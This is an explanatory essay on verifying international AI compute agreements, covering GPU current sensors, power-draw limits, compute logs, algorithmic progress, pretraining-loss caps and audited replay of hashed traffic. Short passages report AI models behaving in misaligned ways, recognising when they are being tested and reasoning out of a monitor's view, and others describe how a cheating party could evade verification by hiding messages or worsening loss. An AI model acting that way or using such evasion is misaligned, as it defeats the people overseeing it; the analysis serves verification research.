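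A current sensor on each chip's power supply shows much more. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a GPU while it was idle, training or running inference. The sensor was a coil around the supply cable, so it did not depend on the GPU's own software. Kimpson then fitted a statistical model to only the permitted activities, idling and inference, and used it to flag anything that looked different. A verifier would therefore not need examples of every way to cheat.

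The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the short stretches of recording that contained training, even when Kimpson used five strategies to disguise it. In a continuous test that alternated training with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That is a good result for one chip, but a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day at the same rate. This estimate is very rough because it is based on a single alarm. A verifier could ignore isolated alarms and react only when many chips raised alarms together, as they would during a large training run, but it would still have to investigate some alarms. An honest prover might then have to disclose code to show that an alarm was false.

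The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the reference, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 per cent of idle time, which made the omission obvious. But if the operator secretly trained a model while making the reference recording, the monitor could miss later training and raise no alarm during declared work. The warhead comparison had the same weakness, because it depended on a trustworthy reference warhead. To be sure of the recording, the verifier would have to know what the chip was running at the time. Scher and Thiergart think classification by power use could become feasible if the prover granted temporary access to its code, but that check would no longer rely on hardware alone.

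### How much work can a power reading rule out?

A cap on total compute requires the verifier to know how much calculation took place, and power use is a poor measure of that. The power a chip draws is

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation uses and P₀ is everything else, such as cooling and idle power. The meter shows only P. The energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. The same reading could therefore come from a little energy-hungry calculation or a lot of efficient calculation.

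Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derive the largest amount of hidden work that a power reading cannot exclude. Let h be the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. Honest declared work could cost anything from r_low to r_high per operation, and hidden work costs at least r_hidden. The last unknown is e, the uncertainty about overhead energy, divided by the number of operations the machine could perform at full capacity. As a share of that capacity, hidden work can be at most

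(h(r_high − r_low) + e) ÷ r_hidden

The numerator is the energy the prover could save on declared work and overhead without making the total look suspicious, and the division converts it into hidden operations. With invented values of 0.5 for h, 0.8 and 1.2 for the energy per honest operation, 0.5 for the energy per hidden operation and 0.05 for e, the result is 0.25 ÷ 0.5, or half the machine's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, so the limit is the smaller of this result and the number of operations that fit in that time.

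Measurements on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst case in which hidden work equals 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in terms of the declared work, and hidden work might use a number format that the chip processes faster. The worst case assumes that every unknown favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible in practice, but an actual schedule of jobs hid at least 0.41. The analysis assumes a perfect meter and a prover that does all the work it declares, so a real verifier would do no better without more information.

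Extra restrictions, including letting the verifier rerun the declared work, lowered the limit to 0.059. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is still the work of 5,900 chips, enough to count as large-scale in Baker and colleagues' framework. Rerunning the work also means running the prover's code, even if the verifier never reads it.

These findings are compatible with Kimpson's good results in November. The November experiment used the pattern of the current over time to detect a different kind of work, whereas in these findings Kimpson and colleagues used total energy to estimate the number of operations. A sensor might be good at detecting that a chip reserved for inference is training, but still be unable to show whether a permitted training run stayed below its cap.

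Sensors can also reveal more than the verifier is supposed to know. Kimpson and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers recovered a model's architecture and settings from the magnetic field around a GPU, or from the traffic between a chip and its memory. A precise sensor could therefore expose one of the short secrets that a rival could copy. The prover could insist on an information barrier like those used for warheads, but the verifier would then have to trust a computer it could not fully examine. A simple meter was attractive because it avoided this problem.

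Meters inside the chips could in principle count operations directly. Ansari rates 20 hardware methods and lists these meters among those that still need research. Developing them could take 18 months to four years, and it would be another four years before enough chips had them. Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature.

### Reading the company's logs

None of these sensors can check a limit on the share of compute spent on research, because a research experiment and a routine training job may use the same chips in the same way. In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to slow the development of more capable AI, proposed that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute and let outside auditors check the figures.

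Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any restriction short of switching the chips off needs verified disclosures of how compute is allocated. Even a rule delaying a company's internal use of a new model could fail if the company ran the model on unmonitored chips. Auditors would have to confirm that the company uses its visible compute as it says and has no other compute, much as in Baker and colleagues' framework. Lifland also wants to limit research itself, because delaying only the training runs would let improved methods accumulate until somebody used or stole them.

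*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a log in which the company would record each job's owner or user, chip type, time and GPU-hours. For inference, the log would also include the model, the number of tokens and whether the company later trains on the output. It would include the conversation itself unless the customer has a contract under which the company keeps no data. For research jobs, it would include the code, the datasets, whether an AI agent started the job, and any further jobs that job started.

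AI systems and human reviewers then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. Experimenting with new algorithms, preparing training data and training better models all count, as does safety research that also improves capabilities. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot define the boundary sharply. A reviewer can tell how big an experiment was from its GPU-hours, but usually has to look at the code and data to judge its purpose.

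The public would see much less. In one example, the company reports every two weeks how it used its compute, with 64 per cent going to capabilities research, 19 per cent to serving customers, 7 per cent sitting idle and the rest going to smaller categories. It also describes perhaps 30 projects, chosen at random in proportion to their compute, from those it classed as not improving capabilities. If the company had mislabelled 5 per cent of the compute in that class, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 79 per cent of the time, though readers might not recognise it from the description.

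Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version could withstand serious pressure to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure, but this is a forecast for a system nobody has yet set up. An error of that size could also matter a good deal. If it means 6 per cent of a company's total compute, one that reported using 20 per cent for capabilities research might be using 26 per cent, almost a third more.

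Auditors could read less by concentrating on the largest jobs. To curb automated AI research, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that auditors check whether the jobs that use the most compute are for capabilities research. Small experiments would then stay private, but the largest jobs are likely to include the methods a rival would most like to see, those that had already worked in small experiments.

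## Do compute limits still bind when algorithms improve?

A cap on training compute appeals to a prover because an auditor can check it by adding up operations, without judging what the research is for. But the cap limits how much compute a developer uses to train a model, not how capable the model is. Training methods keep improving, so capabilities that the cap puts out of reach this year may be achievable under it in a year or two, without anybody breaking the agreement.

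### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

E = A × C

C is the number of operations in a training run, and A is how much each operation achieves relative to a starting year, when A was 1. If a new method achieves with 10²⁵ operations what used to take 10²⁶, A has risen tenfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress the same way, as a fall in the compute a developer needs to reach a given capability.

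Suppose two states cap each training run at 10²⁶ operations and A rises sixfold a year. After two years A is 36, so a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. To keep capability constant, the states would have to halve the cap every four or five months, bringing it to 10²⁶ ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10²⁴, after two years.

A lower cap is also harder to verify because fewer chips are needed to reach it. In the earlier example, a site with 10,000 chips needed 116 days to reach 10²⁶. The table shows how many of the same chips would be needed to reach the lowered cap in that time, at four rates of progress taken from published estimates.

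| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a run of 10²⁶ is worth after two years | Cap that would hold capability still | Chips that could reach the lowered cap in 116 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,100 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 280 |
| 16 times | 2.6 × 10²⁸ | 3.9 × 10²³ | 39 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 2.8 × 10²² | 3 |

Baker and colleagues designed their verification framework for work on thousands of chips. After two years of sixfold progress, inspectors would be looking for 280 chips, which fit in four racks. The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because nobody has shown that such fast progress can continue on so few chips. But even the slower rates would soon make a hidden site much harder to find.

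### How fast do algorithms improve?

The sixfold figure comes from work by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first needed a measure of capability that covers several years, which no single benchmark provides, since weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones near 100 per cent. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using the formula

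score = σ(α(M − D))

where M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. With α at 1, a model one unit better scores 73 per cent.

The next step was to separate the gains from more compute from the gains from better software. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten times more compute adds 0.4 units of capability and that better software adds 0.31 units a year at constant compute. A year of software progress is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.31/0.4), or about six. Using real data on leading models, Epoch AI also reports that developers need around six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability.

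In the same month, MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The paper starts from an older finding that pretraining efficiency rose about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. For models from 2023 to 2025, with later stages of training included, it puts the gain at 16 to 60 times a year. For each of several levels of capability, the analyst found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through those models to get a yearly rate. The median rate across levels was 16 times, and an average weighted by the analyst's own judgment was about 60.

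The two estimates measure somewhat different things. The sixfold figure measures how efficiently leading developers train their best models. MIRI's figure measures catch-up, meaning how little compute others later need to match a level that a leader has already reached. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks like a huge improvement. The commenter expected the method to give results close to earlier work if those two models were excluded.

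That objection seems right about the leaders' methods, but catch-up may still be what matters for a hidden project trying to reproduce a known capability. Followers can also learn from stronger models, for example by training on their answers, but an effective cap would leave them fewer such models. MIRI's forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200.

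Both analyses also depend on outside estimates of how much compute closed developers use. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and his colleague Sam McCandlish said that people had typically overestimated the compute used for Claude. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were the most capable available at the time. If outsiders overestimated compute by more for recent models than for older ones, efficiency has been rising faster than the published estimates suggest.

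### What a count of operations leaves out

Kaplan also wrote that recent growth in capability had come mostly from algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, he thought a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any one run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ as the threshold for their main duties. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, although McCandlish expects this to bring in more Anthropic models than models from most competitors.

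The disclosure worried some people who favour international limits. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, and noted that the totals included reinforcement learning. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" left room for the strongest models to have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods would cut this to about 10²⁶. If so, the cap in the example would have blocked Anthropic's best model as of June when the company trained it, but would just allow the same model to be trained with the newer methods.

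A verifier who knows C but not A therefore knows how large a run was, but not how capable a model it could have produced. A depends on the architecture and the training recipe, which the prover most wants to hide. The two states could avoid inspecting algorithms by agreeing in advance to lower the cap on a fixed schedule, but they would have to guess how fast algorithms will improve. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, the right cap after two years is 400 times lower than if they improve threefold a year.

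Even a published count of training compute can let rivals work out how efficient a developer's methods are, though not what they are, if they can also test the finished model. That may be enough to persuade them to look for those methods. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, says laboratories usually keep these totals secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish accepted that publishing Anthropic's would hurt the company competitively but thought the issue too important for it to stay silent.

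### Would a cap slow the search for better algorithms?

So far we have assumed that A rises by itself, but developers have to find better methods, which takes a lot of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argued in 2025 that limits on compute may therefore slow algorithmic progress too. Suppose a cap halves the compute available for experiments, and researchers then make half as many discoveries, each multiplying A by the same factor as before. If A would otherwise have grown sixfold each year, it now grows by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. After two years it has grown 6-fold instead of 36-fold.

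Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers still need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. But a cap on each training run leaves a developer free to run as many small experiments as it likes. Only a cap on total computing power, such as a limit on the number of chips, would restrict algorithm research as a whole.

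Some methods also work better in larger runs, so their measured value depends on how much compute developers already have. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments comparing the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with an older design. Using the transformer was worth having six times as much compute at about 10¹⁵ operations, and 28 times as much at 10¹⁷. Extrapolated to the scale at which the transformer was introduced in 2017, the gain was about 91 times. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* finds that the most important innovations of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also work best at large scale. If runs stopped growing, these gains would stop growing too, and the sixfold rate of improvement, which comes from years when runs grew rapidly, might not continue.

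Recent evidence, however, suggests that better algorithms can weaken compute limits. Magic, an American developer that says it lacks the 100,000 chips of its largest competitors, concentrated on efficiency. Its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the company matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times fewer operations, for roughly $500,000. That run used about half the compute of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. A second run, with ten times as much compute, produced a model that predicted text better than every public pretrained model. Both runs were far below a cap of 10²⁶ operations.

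It is hard to estimate how much compute Magic used to find these methods, as it is for most innovations. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds up the operations in the published experiments behind two families of open models, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek's. But papers tend to leave out failed attempts. In the earlier example of a laboratory that tried 50 ideas to find one that worked, the whole search took 150 units of compute, but a paper on the successful idea might report only 21. A cap on compute plausibly slows the discovery of new methods, but the effect is poorly measured, so negotiators could not safely rely on it to keep A constant.

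### Limiting the result instead

If A × C is what matters and A is secret, a treaty could limit a measure that reflects both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed pretraining loss, which falls when a developer adds compute or finds better methods. Developers would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

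Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a text it has not seen and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Testers take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, find its negative natural logarithm, and average the results over the text:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Pachocki also calls this measure log-perplexity. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761. These losses mean that the typical probability (the geometric mean) the models gave the correct token rose from 37 per cent for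 GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for Astra.

Unlike benchmark scores, the measure does not soon reach a maximum. Developers can obtain it before reinforcement learning begins, while a model is still incomplete, and a verifier could interpret it without knowing the recipe.

Kaplan agreed that loss is useful for research and forecasting, but raised three objections to using it as a limit. The first was that loss misses everything models learn through reinforcement learning, which Pachocki had also acknowledged. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures Kaplan used. They come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on the method of Ho and colleagues.

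| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a loss cap. In 19 downloadable reasoning models, capability at a constant loss rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 per cent of the 13.3-point rise for the best downloadable models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If closed models behave the same way, a loss cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, since developers who could not improve pretraining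 would put more work into the later stages.

The second objection is that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without making the model worse. It could change how it ends pretraining, or train partly for a goal other than predicting the next token. This would barely hurt the developer commercially, because customers don't choose a model for its pretraining loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. Auditors would easily notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the pretraining code and data, and train the model further to check for hidden abilities. Enforcing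 the limit could therefore require developers to disclose the recipe it was meant to keep private.

Kaplan's last objection concerns safety. If pretraining is capped, laboratories might turn to smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to behave badly. Anthropic scored four recent Claude models for misaligned behaviour, which goes against their developers' intentions. The smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, where lower is better. As Kaplan acknowledged, this is weak evidence, because the largest model was also the best at recognising that it was being tested. More pretraining also carries a risk, because models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read.

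Larsen and colleagues share some of these doubts but still support the proposal, because a temporary slowdown is useful and the parties could amend the rules later. They worry more that researchers would keep finding better methods while the cap stopped companies from using them. Someone who stole those methods, or a company that left the agreement, could then advance very quickly. They would therefore also limit research on pretraining algorithms.

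Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. These include a capability index, tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures for all models, including unreleased ones. The capability index would catch o3. Kaplan argues that developers would be reluctant to fake a low score because a weaker product would lose customers.

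That argument works less well between states. A government with a secret military model has no customers to lose, and it could show inspectors a weaker version. A capability limit also takes effect late. The developer has to finish a model before anyone can find that it exceeds the limit, and by then the weights exist and can be stolen.

### What a loss curve gives away

Pachocki admitted that publishing OpenAI's curve would show competitors more clearly where the company stood. The curve covers 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Competitors could infer that OpenAI had found a way to improve pretraining again, and roughly when. They also learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss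 of 0.732.

Kaplan's reply revealed as much about Anthropic, because rivals now know that the company has a considerably stronger model than the one it sells. Its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, had a loss of 0.237 on the company's own test, while unreleased models reached 0.231 in September and 0.225 in November. The November model scored 186.3 on the capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

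Raschka wished OpenAI had plotted its losses against training compute, which would have helped separate better methods from larger runs. Anthropic came closer when it published, on the same day, its losses and a rough upper limit on the compute used for most of its 2026 models. A rival that knew each model's loss and training compute could estimate A, but it would still have to find the methods itself.

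Comparing 0.237 with 0.761 does not show that Anthropic's models predict text better, because each company used its own data and units. How a model divides text also affects the result. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, but one divides it into 250 tokens and the other into 200. If the negative logarithms total 200 for both, the loss per token is 0.8 for the first and 1.0 for the second, while the loss per character is 0.2 for both.

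Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord also suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact of measurement, partly because OpenAI tested its models on code, which newer models train on more. Mowshowitz doubted this, and Ivanov found that testing downloadable models on code instead of web pages made little difference.

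### How could a rival check the number?

OpenAI measured loss on its own private codebase. A foreign verifier would have neither that code nor the model, so it could not repeat the test. If OpenAI handed over the code to prove the result, it would reveal another secret, and any developer that obtained the code could train on it.

The test data are easier to fix. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could readily make a shared test set for all the leading companies. The third party could use text written after the models finished training, as Ivanov did, and keep it secret until the day of the test. The prover would run its model on its own machines and report only the total of the negative logarithms and the number of characters. The verifier would learn almost nothing about the weights or the recipe from these two numbers.

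A low loss on fresh text would be convincing evidence that a model is strong, since a weak model cannot predict such text well. Under a cap, however, the prover has to show that its loss is not too low, and it can produce a high loss by testing a weaker model. The verifier would need proof that the prover had tested the model it declared, which cryptography might provide without revealing the weights. It would also need to know that the prover had not deliberately worsened the model's loss and had no better model elsewhere. Counting chips can help check for a hidden model, but someone the verifier trusts may have to examine how the prover trained the declared model to rule out a deliberately worsened loss.

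## Can computations be checked without showing weights or code?

A prover can keep a record of what its chips calculated, lock it against later changes, and reveal small parts of it only when a verifier asks. *What Does it Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit, proposes checking AI training this way (Chinchilla is a language model). Each AI chip would occasionally log a trace of the weights in its memory. The prover would declare its training runs and keep each run's data, code and intermediate copies of the weights. Inspectors would collect the logs from a random sample of chips and ask the prover to match each trace to a declared run. To test a declaration, they would rerun short stretches of the training and compare the resulting weights with the record.

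*A new model for compute center verification*, a forum post, calls Shavit's plan promising, but the plan requires both sides to trust the chips to log accurately. Newer proposals move the logging from the chips to the cables.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

These proposals use commitments, which are short fingerprints that fix a piece of data without showing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, often 256 bits. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. Once the prover has handed over the hash, it cannot swap the file. If the verifier later asks for the file, it can hash the file it receives and compare the two strings.

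A verifier that can guess the data behind a hash can confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results. It could therefore learn that the prover had loaded a well-known public file, unless the parties add random digits to the data before hashing it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to commit the prover to all the data entering and leaving a data centre. Every cable to the outside world would have a network tap, a device that copies or fingerprints the data passing through the cable. The tap would hash the contents of each packet and send only the hashes to the verifier.

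Each packet also has a header, and computers can set some of its values freely. A cheat could hide messages in those values or in the timing of the packets. The device would therefore replace those values with random numbers that the prover and verifier generate together, so that neither can choose them, and would forward the packets at regulated times.

The prover worries instead that the verifier's tap will send out more than hashes. A glass splitter would divide the light leaving the tap so that both sides receive exactly the same signal. The prover could then calculate the hashes from its own copy of the traffic and check that the tap had sent nothing else. The splitter is made of fused glass fibres, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. A modern chip is much harder to inspect, because a saboteur can alter one by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. Cankaya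 and colleagues therefore avoid any processor that both sides would have to trust.

Taps on the outside cables are meant to stop the prover from getting the results of a forbidden computation out of the building unnoticed, but they cannot stop it from running the computation inside. The taps work only if guards and sensors ensure there is no other way out. The prover also has to store the original data for as long as the agreement requires. Services that stream their answers one token at a time add about 200 bytes of packaging to each token, so a site producing ten million tokens a second would have to store around 170 terabytes a day for the packaging alone.

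### From the cable to the verdict

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a complete system that includes these taps. Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract.

1. The request reaches a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the summary leaves the same way. The tap handles both as part of one stream of bytes, along with other customers' requests, file transfers and staff logins.
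2. The tap hashes the stream in pieces and sends out the hashes. The prover and verifier each record when a hash arrives, because a timestamp from the tap could itself carry a hidden message.
3. The prover checks the hashes against its own copy and stores the original traffic. It also adds an entry to a manifest, a list of what each range of hashes contains. The entry might state that hashes 5,001 to 5,040 are the answer to one request.
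4. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, including number 5,012. It sends its choice through a one-way optical link into an isolated audit room inside the prover's building.
5. The prover feeds in the original traffic for those hashes, the manifest entries and the information needed to repeat the calculation.
6. The room contains at least three separate computer systems. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each checks that the traffic matches the hashes, reassembles the request and runs the model on it again, which is called replay.
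7. Each system then applies the agreement's rules. It might check that the model is on an approved list and that the customer was not using it for something the parties have banned.
8. If the systems agree, a short answer in an agreed format leaves the room through a link that both sides can watch. When there is no problem, it may consist only of the hashes the verifier asked about.

If the prover cannot produce the original traffic, or the traffic does not match its hash, the prover has failed the check. If the replay gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the systems disagree, nothing leaves the room and the parties have to investigate.

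Cankaya leaves open how they would do that. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory, causing a mismatch that would look the same as one caused by cheating. A verifier that excuses every mismatch as a fault will not deter anyone, but the agreement will soon collapse if it treats every fault as a violation. The draft asks the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly thorough investigations, ending with a decision on whether the mismatch came from a fault or from cheating.

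### How many checks are enough?

The audit room does not have to repeat all the prover's work. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the violation rate is 0.1 per cent, the chance that 3,000 checks find at least one violation is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. So if 3,000 checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can rule out a violation rate above 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 per cent at the same confidence takes about 300 clean checks, and ruling out one above 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000.

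The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so a site that handles a billion requests a day needs no more checks than one that handles a million. This is why the audit room can be small. The prover cannot alter the records that the verifier picks, because it committed to all of them beforehand.

The formula holds only if checking a false record always reveals it. If it does so only half the time, the chance that 3,000 checks will find at least one violation, when 0.1 per cent of records are false, falls from 95 to 78 per cent. On a site with a billion requests a day, 0.1 per cent is a million requests. Sampling therefore suits rules that a cheat has to break many times to gain much, such as a ban on large training runs. It is nearly useless against a single forbidden request, which 3,000 checks on a billion requests would find about 0.0003 per cent of the time.

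Cankaya argues that imperfect detection is good enough because a state that cheats on a treaty wants to hide its cheating. As in Coe and Vaynman's model, a state will not cheat if it risks losing more than it expects to gain. However, a state that expected a decisive advantage from one training run might accept a large risk.

### Why replay has to be exact

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps only three significant figures can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

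An AI chip splits long sums into parts and works on them at the same time. The order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests the chip handles together (the batch size). The same model can therefore give slightly different numbers for the same request. Sometimes the difference changes which token the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs too.

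A verifier could accept answers that are nearly right, but a cheat could then hide messages or extra work within the tolerance. Checks would also produce false alarms. If one in a thousand honest replays failed to match, 3,000 checks would produce about three false alarms, as many alarms as a real violation rate of 0.1 per cent would cause.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that most of this apparent randomness is predictable. In tests with two widely used inference programs, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results as long as the type of chip, the software, the number format, the way the model was divided among chips and the batch size stayed the same. The contents of the other requests in the batch could vary without changing the result. Because the other conditions rarely change, the prover would have to log only one extra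 whole number, the batch size, each time the model runs.

The exception was some compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive. A prover would have to avoid such software. Developers had already found another way to make results repeatable, by forcing the chips to add in the same order whatever the batch size. One version cut the chips' output by about 20 per cent, though DeepSeek reports a much smaller loss for its own.

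Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. It reproduced a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a model with four billion weights, although most of the tests covered single parts of the model. A verifier could use such a program to check a calculation without owning the chips that performed it. The program is a proof of concept, not yet optimized for speed, and the experiments did not cover training.

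Exact replay, however, requires some of the secrets the system is supposed to protect. The replay machine must have the exact weights, the software versions, any code the developer wrote to speed up its chips, and details of how the developer divides the model among chips.

### Who owns the replay machine?

If the verifier trusts the replay machine, it can be sure which program ran. The machine's software can compare the weights with those of approved models, look for steps that change the weights, and count the operations. But the prover's weights and code are then on a machine that a rival government controls. The weights would take centuries to leak at a kilobit a second, but a written training recipe would take minutes. Cankaya warns that a leak of fewer than ten bits from the audit room could matter. The room might need only three racks of equipment, so the prover can guard it far more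 strictly than a whole data centre. But the prover would have to guard a room like this at every monitored site, or send its secrets to a shared room elsewhere.

Even failed checks could leak information. A sabotaged computer in the room could be programmed to give a wrong result, so that the systems disagree and no answer comes out. The verifier learns one bit from whether an answer appears. The draft therefore proposes a limit on unexplained faults. If the parties allow ten faults in 3,000 checks, the computer could convey about 94 bits through which ten checks fail. That is far less than the 800,000 bits in a 100-kilobyte recipe, but it could answer 94 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the prover uses a particular published method.

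Honest answers also need limits, because twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility among a million. A prover would therefore want to approve every program before the room runs it. In the draft, a small, simple computer could check that both sides had signed the program.

The two sides would then have to agree on a program that recognises forbidden training, including methods not yet invented. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that no program can correctly judge what every other program does, so the parties would have to restrict the kinds of code the prover may run or accept some mistakes. An approved list avoids this problem for inference, because the software only has to confirm that the weights and code are identical to an approved set. Someone still has to decide what goes on the list. Cankaya suggests that a model might have to pass a standard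 set of tests first.

If the prover owns the replay machine instead, the verifier's equipment never handles the secrets. The prover's machine repeats a task, and the verifier checks the hashes of the inputs and outputs. The verifier knows how much data there was, and it can use the machine's speed and running time to calculate the most computation it could have done. But it does not know what the program did. A training program would reproduce its results as faithfully as an inference program, so the verifier needs a way to tell them apart from outside.

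### Telling training from inference by size

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing inference from frontier training by whether the workload is compartmentalised. A compartmentalised workload divides into separate tasks that all start from the same frozen copy of the weights and code, and each task stays below set limits on input data, output data and compute. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that training a leading model cannot have it.

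Inference fits because each answer depends only on the frozen model and the customer's request, whereas a model's final weights depend on all the training data. Suppose the input limit allows a request of a million tokens, which is 2 megabytes at two bytes per token. The table compares this with training a trillion-weight model.

| Task | Data needed besides the frozen copy | Compared with the limit |
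|---|---|---|
| Answering a request of a million tokens | 2 megabytes | At the limit |
| A whole training run on a trillion tokens | 2 terabytes | A million times too much |
| One step in the middle of that run | 10 terabytes | Five million times too much |

A training run on a trillion tokens is small by current standards. It would also exceed the limit on compute by a factor of at least a million, since training on a token takes more calculation than reading it.

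The last row shows why the prover could not call each training step a separate task. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, which are not in the frozen copy. The prover would have to supply them as input, along with the running averages that training software keeps for each weight. At ten bytes per weight, this comes to 10 terabytes. A cheat who found a way to train with a thousandth of that data per task would still be far over the limit.

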